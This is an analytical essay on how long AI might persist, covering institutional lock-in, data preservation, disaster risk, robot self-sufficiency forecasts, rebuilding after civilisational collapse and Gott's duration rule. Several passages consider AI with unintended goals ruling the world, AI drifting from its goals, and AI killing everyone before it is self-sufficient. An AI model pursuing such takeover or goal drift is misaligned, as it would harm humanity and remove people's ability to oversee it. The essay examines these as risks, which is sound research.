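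They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but not that it is more intelligent than that. They also say that lock-in might not be possible as soon as such AI exists, because developers might need more time to make it stable enough.

### The argument for lock-in

Founders have trouble controlling what happens after their deaths, partly because they can't write down instructions for every situation. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about later technologies. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing an institution's goals in an AI instead. The founders could spend a long time teaching it exactly what they meant, including how to handle difficult cases, and then keep an unchanged copy for the institution to start up and consult about new dilemmas. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher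 William MacAskill, compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

The institution also needs staff to carry out its goals. People have their own ambitions, and they age and die, so each generation can change course. AI systems don't age, and copies can replace any that break. Longer lives alone might not make the institution last much longer, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years if nobody aged. Loyalty would probably matter more. A coup usually needs soldiers or officials who join it or let it happen, and an AI army that shared the institution's goals would do neither.

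Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably loyal. Finnveden and colleagues think developers could solve the problem with enough time, partly because a dominant institution could ban competing systems and then use slow, expensive methods to check its own. If they don't, AI with unintended goals could end up ruling the world, which would matter enormously to people, though AI would still exist.

Finnveden and colleagues also consider rebels and outsiders. They suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers jointly set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. It would have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling in space beyond its reach. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight NVIDIA A100 chips, which together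 may match the computing power of a human brain. At that price, constant surveillance would have cost about $88,000 per person a year. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, according to estimates they cite. Even at the slower rate, surveillance would cost about $2,400 per person a year after twenty years, roughly a sixth of the world's present output per person. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

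Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to those goals. They are most confident about lock-in for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by stopping technological progress altogether. Lasting for trillions of years would mean leaving the solar system and perhaps meeting aliens, but they give at least a 20 per cent chance that this is feasible. They do not predict that anyone will build such an institution.

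The assumed agreement would be hard to reach, because countries have barely begun to discuss inspections. MacAskill suggests that one country or alliance might instead become dominant, which he thinks is reasonably likely in the decades after human-level AI arrives. He also suggests that rival countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it, provided they could check each other's systems.

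MacAskill adds that an institution could start with modest security and extend it. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. If it had a 5 per cent chance of failing in each period, however long, it would have about a 42 per cent chance of surviving the seventeen periods needed to last a million years. If it instead had a 5 per cent chance of failing every ten years, it would probably fall within 140 years. The argument therefore holds only if safeguards improve as fast as the periods lengthen. On this schedule, the Venetian Republic, which lasted about 1,100 years, would have completed only six periods.

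Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution that lasted this long could protect democracy and basic rights, or permanently enforce badly chosen values. MacAskill worries particularly about dictators. He thinks the population might sincerely support one, because most new beings would be AI systems whose preferences the regime had chosen.

### Error correction and storage

Because a model's weights are digital, computers can preserve them exactly. The simplest way to correct errors is to store several copies of every bit and use the value that most of them share. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up about 12.5 trillion bits. Suppose each stored bit has a 0.1 per cent chance of flipping in a year, which is far worse than on a real disk, and a computer compares and corrects the copies every year. The chance that even one bit of the model would be wrong after a million years is about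 8 per cent with fifteen copies and about 0.03 per cent with seventeen. Modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

A similar method protects calculations. Several machines carry out each part of the work, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next part. Finnveden and colleagues note that the number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from a million operations to a trillion would therefore require only about twice as many machines.

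This works only while something keeps checking and copying the data, because ordinary storage doesn't last. Hard disks typically last several years, and manufacturers rate magnetic tape for about thirty. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public code in a former Arctic coal mine, on 186 reels of film designed to last 1,000 years. Kimi K3 would fill about fourteen of these reels. Microsoft has stored data in glass that it expects to last 10,000 years. The lifespans for film and glass are extrapolations, since neither product has existed long enough to confirm them.

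An institution that stored its archive on tape would have to copy it about 33,000 times in a million years. Copying wouldn't damage the data, but the institution might fail to make one of the copies. To have an even chance of never failing, it would have to keep the chance of failure below about 1 in 48,000 each time. With glass, it would have to copy the archive only 100 times and could tolerate a chance of failure of about 1 in 140 each time.

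### Disasters that destroy every copy

Keeping copies in different places protects them from local accidents. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and the institution replaces lost copies at the end of every year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is

0.01^10 = 10^−20

With repairs, the chance of losing all ten copies over a million years is only 10^−14. Without them, it would be about 60 per cent within 300 years.

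A single cause that could destroy all ten copies at once changes the result completely. If it has a yearly chance q, the chance of loss within T years is

1 − (1 − q)^T ≈ 1 − e^(−qT)

If the chance of losing every copy is one in a million each year, the chance of loss over a million years is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. Adding an eleventh copy to a set of ten would make almost no difference if the same disaster could destroy it too.

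| Yearly chance of a shared disaster | Chance of loss in 1,000 years | Chance of loss in 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% |

Humanity's risk from natural disasters is also roughly one in a million a year. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance this century that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or a collapse without recovery. They argue that AI would be safer than people, provided it didn't need people to maintain it, partly because diseases can't infect it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust, which can block sunlight and kill crops for years, but AI could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

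The risk of disasters with artificial causes that affect every site is much harder to estimate. If every site runs the same software, one fault or attack could disable them all. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about threats from hostile groups, because a single hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. Running different software at each site would therefore probably protect AI better than adding sites.

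### Spreading into space

Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years as the Sun changes, and the Sun will probably swallow it in seven or eight billion. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could survive this by settling a few nearby planetary systems. It could also spread through the galaxy, with each settlement keeping an exact copy of the original goals and an agreed way to resolve disputes if two settlements later met.

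Settling even one other star system would greatly reduce the risk from natural disasters. If each of two systems has a one-in-a-million chance of destruction every year, the yearly chance that one of them is destroyed is about 2 in a million. If the survivor takes 1,000 years to resettle the other, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is destroyed before it finishes. The yearly chance of losing both is therefore about 2 × 10^−9, or about 0.2 per cent over a million years, compared with 63 per cent for a single system. Distance would give less protection against a software fault, which one settlement could send to the other in a routine update.

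MacAskill has another reason to expect space settlement to make AI institutions last. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely, even if no single power dominates. He calculates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The spacecraft would carry AI and tiny robots that could build industry on arrival.

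No one has built anything like this, but an institution with a million years would not need such speed. At its present speed, Voyager 1 would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. It would be harder to make a machine that still worked when it arrived and could then build everything else it needed. AI that depends on people on Earth would therefore be no safer in space.

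### What self-sufficient AI would need

*Self-sufficient AI* can run, repair and replace its own hardware and power supply without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more demanding definition in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. If every human suddenly died, her self-sufficient AI population could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely. Persistence doesn't require growth, but AI would still have to do several kinds of work that people do now:

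- **Power:** run and repair power stations and the grid, and replace them as they wear out.
- **Mining:** find, extract and refine quartz, metals and other materials.
- **Chipmaking:** make wafers and chips, along with the machines and chemicals that fabs use.
- **Repair:** maintain data centres, factories, transport and the robots that do the maintenance.
- **Defence:** protect all of this from attack, sabotage, pollution and events such as solar storms.

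One large fab could make enough replacement AI chips. If 8 per cent of ten million AI chips failed each year, AI would have to replace 800,000 annually. At sixty chips to a wafer, with half the chips faulty, that would take about 27,000 wafers, not counting memory. A large fab can process that many in just over a week. But the fab depends on thousands of suppliers, and robots would have to do enough of every supplier's work to keep it open.

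A highly mechanised industry can still be far from self-sufficient. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives the example of farming, where tractors and harvesters have made farmers enormously more productive, but output would still fall to zero if every farmer stopped work. She calls the point at which machines can just barely keep an industry going by themselves *adequacy*. This threshold matters most for whether AI lasts, because even a slow and wasteful industry can keep AI running if it replaces chips faster than they fail.

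### Robots and factories in 2026

Factories operated a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year. The federation's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. Even South Korea, the most automated country, has only about one for every nine. According to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, 59 per cent of new robots handle materials or tend machines, and 16 per cent weld or solder.

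Humanoid robots could in principle do a wider range of jobs, including repairs in places designed for people. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped over 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who said China alone had shipped more than 40,000 in the first six. These figures conflict, perhaps because they use different definitions. Vedomosti adds that shops, amusement parks and public transport account for most of the recent growth, while use in factories and warehouses is still mainly experimental.

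Humanoid robots are still much slower than skilled workers at one wheel-bearing factory in China. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen robots that load parts there, with a success rate above 98 per cent. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn to grip the parts steadily. Each loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. After a year, they had handled over 60,000 parts, which would take one skilled worker about 250 hours. According to the article, harder jobs in car-making, such as welding and fitting wiring, will probably remain beyond humanoids for at least another eight years.

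Robots have also started to work on AI hardware. A factory in Shanghai uses robotic arms to fit memory cards into servers, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. The arms' maker demonstrated this at a trade fair, where another company showed a robot inserting the optical parts that connect machines in AI data centres. These are useful steps towards self-sufficiency, but people still make, deliver and repair the robots.

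### When AI might become self-sufficient

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median forecast of 50 years. Lee sees less than a 10 per cent chance of it in the next 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is that robots aren't clever enough, and AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee is also cautious because delivery robots worked well on a university campus six years ago but still aren't widespread. Either explanation could account for why bearing-factory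 robots are slow and need thousands of practice grasps.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. There could eventually be that many robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, most of which couldn't do much useful work. If useful robots caused demand to surge at the end of 2027, the paper estimates that factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The main shortage would be of precision gears for the joints.

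Durability matters as much as production. A workforce of 30 million robots would need 6 million replacements a year if each robot lasted five years, and more than 1.5 billion if each lasted only a week, as in one of Lee's examples. Repairs would reduce both figures, but other robots would have to do the repairs. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with simpler machines and keep people for the rest. The IFR doesn't expect mass adoption of humanoids as general factory helpers in the near or medium term.

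Forecasts for the wider economy differ just as much. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by someone who spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip factories, estimates that even if humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, chip output would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year instead of 7 per cent. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Both estimates can be right, because the first covers only the next two or three years, while Binder describes an economy that no longer needs human workers. Growth could then be so fast because robots that can do every physical job can also make more robots, as Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* explains.

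Cotra's ten-year forecast looks early, given how little useful work humanoid robots do in 2026. But Lee's 50 years is short compared with the population decline Hanson describes or the industrial decline Greer describes, so if Lee is right, AI could become self-sufficient before either decline had gone very far.

### How it could fail

An archive can preserve a model's weights for a very long time, but it can't preserve the industry that runs them. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the workers' knowledge is tacit. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these jobs because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Trial and error did work for FOGBANK, though it took years.

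Cotra's reply is more convincing for fabs than for their obscure suppliers. Companies have a strong reason to automate a fab, but less reason to automate every small factory that makes valves for it. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that AI can do every task. They also want an institution to keep copies of everything it needs for recovery in many places. Copying model weights is cheap, but duplicating a chip industry is very expensive.

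AI systems might also drift from their original goals. Error correction prevents accidental changes to the data, but an AI that learns about a changing world has to change too, and its goals may change in the process. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting systems to an earlier state, having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more, and taking a majority vote among copies with different experiences. A vote removes random errors but not mistakes that all the copies share. An institution could avoid unsettling ideas altogether, or halt technological progress, but then it might never leave Earth.

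Drift is a much bigger threat to lock-in than to the survival of AI. An institution that no longer served its founders' purpose could still maintain its power stations. AI would be at risk only if the new goals led AI systems to shut themselves down, neglect their own upkeep or fight one another.

Rival AI systems might fight even if their goals never changed. Finnveden and colleagues rule this out by assuming that one institution dominates. MacAskill thinks rivals could also coexist if defence stayed easier than attack, but he acknowledges that such periods have always ended. A war could destroy chip factories or mines that both sides depended on, but AI would be lost only if no group could rebuild. AI would therefore be more likely to survive if several groups could each support themselves.

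AI could also fail by displacing people too early. Cotra points out that if AI systems killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would be "taking themselves down with us". Power grids need constant attention, so most data centres would probably shut down within days or weeks, long before their chips wore out. She accepts that AI might improvise a solution, but it would have very little time.

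The same could happen without hostility. Suppose machines did 99 per cent of the work of sustaining AI, and companies stopped training people for the rest. A pandemic that killed the remaining specialists could then stop production, even if most of humanity survived. Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are. A company could test one factory by sending its staff home for a month, but nobody could easily test the whole supply chain that way.

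## Whether a civilisation that lost AI could build it again

How long it would take to rebuild AI depends mainly on what else had disappeared with it. If a pandemic killed the last chip engineers but left the power stations running, people would have to relearn one industry. After a *civilisational collapse*, a large and lasting fall in population, output and organisation, they might have to start again from farming. History gives a rough idea of the difference:

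| What people could still do | First achieved | Years from then to GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Grow crops | About 9500 BC | About 11,500 |
| Pump water with a steam engine | 1712 | 307 |
| Supply electricity from a public power station | 1882 | 137 |
| Make a transistor | 1947 | 72 |
| Make a microprocessor | 1971 | 48 |

People rebuilding AI would know that it was possible, and they would have books and scrap metal to work with. But they would have less coal and oil that was easy to extract, and probably a smaller population.

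### What survivors would start with

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that humanity would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people. According to a video summary by A Happier World, about 80 million people would survive, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC, but with far better tools and access to everything people had written down. Some of them would probably be engineers or chemists. Getting back to today's technology could still take centuries.

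The video also says that Europe's population recovered about two centuries after the Black Death and Hiroshima's within a decade of the atomic bomb, while Rome's took about 1,400 years to regain its ancient peak. These are recoveries of population rather than technology, and all of them were local. Hiroshima had some trains running within days, but the rest of Japan still had railways and could help, whereas a worldwide collapse would leave no outside region to do so.

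Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher on civilisational collapse, examined the steps in more detail in a draft from 2019 and 2020. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, supervised the work. Farming looks like the easiest step. People in several regions invented it independently once the climate settled after the last ice age. Survivors could get seeds from vaults and make fertiliser from manure, wood ash and crushed bones. With good pre-industrial methods, one farm worker could feed five other people, freeing them for other work. But Rodriguez had become less optimistic by the time the draft came out, mainly because extreme global warming, which could last for hundreds of thousands of years, could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

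Common metals would be easier to get than they were the first time. Dartnell told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the steel in a ruined skyscraper would still be there after 1,000 years, and that even badly corroded metal is a very rich ore. The world has roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel in use, or nearly 400 tonnes for each of 80 million survivors. Old copper wire is almost pure, while today's copper ore is about 99 per cent waste. But the rare metals in electronics would be much harder to recover.

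Survivors could also make their own machine tools. Rodriguez mentions a machinist who built an entire metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Salvaged parts could save a lot of time. The first precise metal screws took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but anyone who finds one can use it to cut more.

Generating electricity takes little more than a magnet spinning inside a coil of wire. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators out of car alternators. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, about half of what the sixteen chips that ran Kimi K3 would use in the same time.

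### Whether there would be enough fuel

Dartnell is more worried about fuel. *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (Dartnell, 2015) concludes that it would be difficult. Dartnell asks whether anybody would have tested the first, wasteful steam engines without plenty of coal, and whether a society could build an internal combustion engine without practising on steam engines first. Those early steam engines turned less than 1 per cent of the coal's energy into useful work. Their owners could afford this because most of them pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel was nearly free.

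Before coal, people lived in what the historian Tony Wrigley called an "organic economy" (Campop, 2024). Nearly all heat came from wood and nearly all movement from muscles, so food, fodder and fuel competed for the same land. The essay *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that industry could not restart the way it first began, because easily accessible fossil fuels were available only once.

A good deal of coal remains near the surface, although the easily reached oil has gone. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dartnell mentions coal deposits in China and Russia. Rodriguez points out that one surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain did in 1850. Its output has since fallen to 66 million tons, according to *Should we buy coal mines?*, an essay about paying to keep coal in the ground. A buyer might have to replace as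 much as $330 million a year in federal royalties for this mine alone.

The mine is a less useful example than it looks. Today's miners remove the rock above the coal with some of the largest machines ever built, so people with shovels would get far less. Wyoming's coal is also unsuitable for making coke, the fuel that blast furnaces use, though it burns well in boilers.

An industrial revolution takes little coal by modern standards. Britain mined roughly 2 billion tonnes between 1750 and 1850, which the world now mines in less than three months. The world's proven reserves are about a trillion tonnes, though much of this is too deep to mine with simple tools. At the present rate of mining, these reserves would last a little over a century, so a society that collapsed in 2200 could have much less coal left to rebuild with than one that collapsed tomorrow. More would be left if the world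 switched to other energy sources first.

Industry also needs intense heat. Dartnell thinks this would be hard to get from sunlight, at least for smelting iron, but a rebuilding society could burn charcoal instead. Brazilian ironworks still use charcoal to make several million tonnes of iron a year, so the method works on an industrial scale.

The land available for growing wood would limit how much steel people could make with charcoal. Making a tonne of steel takes about 25 gigajoules of energy, according to the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, as cited in UnHerd (2022). If a hectare of managed woodland grows 5 tonnes of dry wood a year, each tonne contains 18 gigajoules, and making charcoal wastes half of that energy, one hectare could supply enough charcoal for 1.8 tonnes of steel a year. To match the world's 2019 output of 1.8 billion tonnes, steelmakers would need a billion hectares, about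 a quarter of the world's forests. But 80 million people could make as much steel per person with about 10 million hectares, roughly the area of Iceland. Melting scrap would take less energy than making new steel.

A shortage of fossil fuels would slow recovery and keep industry smaller, but it probably wouldn't prevent recovery. Rivers could supply much of the energy that coal supplied the first time. In the early twentieth century, Norway built fertiliser and aluminium industries on hydroelectric power, although it could buy machinery from countries that had coal.

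Survivors would probably have more to work with after a sudden catastrophe than after a slow decline. A pandemic would leave coal in the ground and machines in the factories. In the decline Greer describes, people would burn the coal and melt down the machines over one or two centuries before anyone started to rebuild.

### Chemicals, transistors and chips

Chipmakers use strong acids and solvents to clean and etch silicon. Sulphuric acid would be harder to make than it used to be, because people have already dug up most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur. Rodriguez suggests roasting pyrite instead, a common mineral that contains sulphur. Wood baked in a sealed container gives off vapours that yield acetone and methanol, which are both solvents.

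Crude semiconductor devices are easy to make. In the Second World War, prisoners built radios in which a pencil point rested on a rusty razor blade. The contact let current through mainly in one direction, which allowed the radio to separate sound from the signal carrying it. A transistor needs a much purer material, and in the early 1950s William Pfann of Bell Laboratories, where the transistor was invented, found a simple way to purify germanium. He melted a narrow section of a germanium rod and moved the molten section slowly from one end to the other. Most impurities stayed in the liquid and collected at the far end, which could then be cut off. People rebuilding the technology could try this with a furnace and a description of the method, without first having to discover how much purity matters, as the original researchers did.

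Simple chips can be made without a modern factory. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 100 transistors in a garage. But he bought his silicon wafers, chemicals and second-hand equipment, and survivors would have to make or find all of these.

Books would help with each of these steps, provided that people could understand them. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez estimates that 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Dartnell worries that library books mostly explain how people do things now, which is too large a jump for a society starting from nothing. An engineer's manual from 1970 would be much more useful to survivors than a paper on extreme ultraviolet lithography. Surviving machines have a similar limitation. The Long Now Foundation's *How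 hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes the view that Roman aqueducts were worthless without a society to maintain and understand them.

Making more advanced chips takes a large economy as well as instructions. Eighty million survivors would be fewer than Stross's lower estimate for maintaining today's technology, although East Germany made simple chips with 17 million people and smuggled equipment. If the survivors' population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach a billion after about 250 years. One of Rodriguez's readers doubted that birth rates would recover, and at today's rates the population would shrink.

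Training would be the last step. A model equal to the smallest GPT-2 takes about 2 × 10^20 operations to train, or about six days on one NVIDIA H200. The Cray-1, the fastest computer of 1976, would have needed about 40,000 years, and ASCI Red, the fastest of 1997, about six years.

AI could therefore return much earlier if a model's weights survived. The Commodore 64, a computer from 1982, has run a tiny story-writing model whose weights would all fit in one thick printed book. A model with 4 billion weights would fill about 15,000 such books, so it would have to survive in computer-readable form.

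### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez starts from a guess that a farming society would take 10,000 years on average to have an industrial revolution. This can only be a guess, since there has been just one. Historians disagree about whether Rome and Song China came close to their own or lacked something that only eighteenth-century Britain had. Rodriguez thinks the average could be 90,000 years if Britain was unusually lucky.

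She then estimates how much each difference from the first time would speed up recovery or slow it down:

| Difference | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and surviving machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as science and property rights | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
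| All of them multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

This gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years if industrial revolutions normally take 10,000 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 if they take 90,000. The largest factor by far is the survival of institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that factor, recovery would be 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the original industrial revolution, so it could be slower, and the first range would become 1,100 to 18,000 years.

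Rodriguez also puts the odds of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. She calculated these figures by comparing the time recovery would take with a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year. She left out war and engineered diseases, and assumed that people would industrialise again if they survived long enough. The figures are therefore too high to use as the overall odds of getting AI back.

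An industrial society might also stop well short of AI. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that "recovery" has no standard definition and proposes defining it as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. A society with nuclear weapons and no microprocessors would meet that definition. The first time, getting from the start of the industrial revolution to GPT-2 took about 250 years. Those years would add little to a recovery that took millennia, but they could more than double the length of one that took 100 years.

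### Whether anyone would try

Given enough time, even a very slow recovery might reach AI. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. On this view, if people neglect the direct route to a capability, progress elsewhere will eventually make that route easy or open another.

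Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop it even though research continued. The first can't apply to today's kind of AI, because people have already built it. The second could apply if every researcher refused to work on AI.

The condition is the weaker part of the argument. A farming society could go for thousands of years with hardly any research, and the conjecture would not apply to it. The conjecture is also only about what people are able to do, so a society could regain the ability to make AI and leave it unused.

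Rodriguez doubts that a fear of technology would stop recovery for long. Every group of survivors would have to share the fear and give up the benefits of technology for centuries or more. A few groups could hardly force a ban on the whole world without advanced weapons and surveillance. If that surveillance used AI, AI would persist as the means of enforcing the ban. Distrust of AI alone would be easier to maintain than distrust of all technology, because people could still have tractors and antibiotics.

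### A model of repeated loss and rebuilding

Suppose that whenever AI exists, there is a chance L each year that people will lose it, and whenever it doesn't exist, there is a chance R each year that they will rebuild it. If p is the chance that AI exists at a given time, then

rate of change of p = R(1 − p) − Lp

Over a long period, losses and recoveries balance, so the right-hand side is zero and

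p = R / (L + R)

If AI lasts 300 years on average, L is 1/300. If rebuilding takes 1,000 years on average, R is 1/1,000 and AI exists 23 per cent of the time. If rebuilding takes only 100 years, the figure is 75 per cent. These rates are only illustrative, but the table of dates suggests that a society that still had electricity might rebuild AI in about a century, while one that had lost its industry could easily take a thousand years.

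Because AI exists now, it takes time for the chance to approach these long-run figures:

| Years from now | No rebuilding | Rebuilding takes 1,000 years | Rebuilding takes 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| 300 | 37% | 44% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 24% | 75% |

A forecast for the next century depends mostly on how likely people are to lose AI, but over a millennium, how quickly they could rebuild it matters just as much.

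In reality, the rates would not stay constant. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough natural resources for one or a few recoveries, but perhaps not many, so R could fall with each collapse. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated this kind of decline in ten imagined futures, each lasting 1,000 years. Technology was active between 38 and 100 per cent of the time. In the worst case, a society's original resources last 240 years. It then lies dormant for a century and recovers only a tenth of those resources, which last 24 years before the next collapse. If this cycle continued well beyond 1,000 years, technology would be active for 24 years in every 124, or about 19 per cent of the time. If each recovery restored 80 per cent of the original resources, the share would be 66 per cent.

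In most of the futures that included collapses, the results depended mainly on how fast a society used its resources and how much it recovered afterwards. Blanco and colleagues chose the values because there are no data to measure them. Their simulated societies always restart after a delay, so the results are not evidence that a real one would. The share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect in the simulation, because any society with resources counts as active. That share would matter a great deal for AI, which needs chipmakers as well as ore.

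Human extinction or a permanent taboo on rebuilding AI would set R to zero. Even a small chance of either changes the long-run result. If 5 per cent of losses were permanent, there would be an average of 20 periods with AI, including the present one, before it disappeared for good. If each period lasted 300 years, with 1,000 years between them, the last would end after about 25,000 years.

Self-sufficient AI would have the opposite effect, pushing L towards zero. If AI could repair and defend itself well enough to reduce the chance of losing it to 1 in 100,000 a year, it would exist 99 per cent of the time even if rebuilding took 1,000 years. People would probably not need to rebuild it either, since such AI might survive human extinction.

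Bostrom doubts that a cycle of collapse and recovery could go on forever. Whatever caused it would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. He expects such a cycle to end eventually, in extinction, a stable civilisation or a transformation of humanity. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose each period of AI has a 10 per cent chance of producing self-sufficient AI that is never lost, and 5 per cent of losses are permanent. The chance that AI ends up lasting is then

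0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69 per cent

Without any rebuilding, it would be only 10 per cent, because the present period would be the only chance.

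## Estimating how long AI will last from its age and from the silence of space

Estimates of the long-run chances of losing and rebuilding AI rest on guessed rates. The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how long something will last from its age alone. He thought of it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique by the physicist Carlton Caves, quotes his account. Gott reasoned that he had come at no special time, so there was a 50 per cent chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He told a friend that the Wall had an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

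### Gott's rule

Gott published the general rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose something has existed for T years and has F years left, where F is unknown. The fraction of its life that has passed is T/(T + F). If we observe it at a random moment, that fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the chance that it is below some value x is simply x. The thing will last at least t more years if the fraction is no more than T/(T + t). Therefore:

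chance of lasting at least t more years = T/(T + t)

AI is 70 years old, counting from the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave it its name. The rule gives it a 50 per cent chance of lasting at least another 70 years, 19 per cent for another 300 and 6.5 per cent for another 1,000. Gott usually leaves out the first and last fortieth of a thing's life to get a 95 per cent range for the time it has left, which runs from 1/39 to 39 times its present age. For AI, that is about 1.8 to 2,730 more years.

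This forecast is that AI will probably disappear within a few centuries, and the only fact about AI it uses is its age. It covers only the first disappearance, so if AI could be rebuilt afterwards, it would be more likely to exist in a given year than these figures imply.

The result also depends heavily on what we count as the same thing:

| What has to last | Age in 2026 | Chance of 300 more years | Chance of 1,000 more years |
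|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, the method behind today's models, since its breakthrough in 2012 | 14 years | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| AI, since 1956 | 70 years | 19% | 6.5% |
| Calculating machines, since Blaise Pascal's of 1642 | 384 years | 56% | 28% |
| Toolmaking | About 3.3 million years | 99.99% | 99.97% |

These figures are consistent because toolmaking could outlast AI, and AI could outlast deep learning if another method replaced it. 1956 is therefore a better starting date than 2012 for estimating whether any AI will exist. But someone who thinks today's models have little in common with the programs of 1956 could reasonably choose 2012, which makes the estimated chance of lasting 300 years only a quarter as high.

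### Tests of the rule

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of his 95 per cent range. On the day his first paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the range. The range was also right for 295, or 94.6 per cent, of the 312 world leaders in power that day whose terms he could settle. These are good results, but the range is wide, with an upper end 1,521 times its lower end.

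Gott accepts that better information gives better forecasts. When his paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president of the United States for 127 days, so the rule put his remaining time in office at between 3 and 4,953 days. Gott used constitutional term limits and the records of earlier presidents to narrow this to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton went on to serve 2,795 more.

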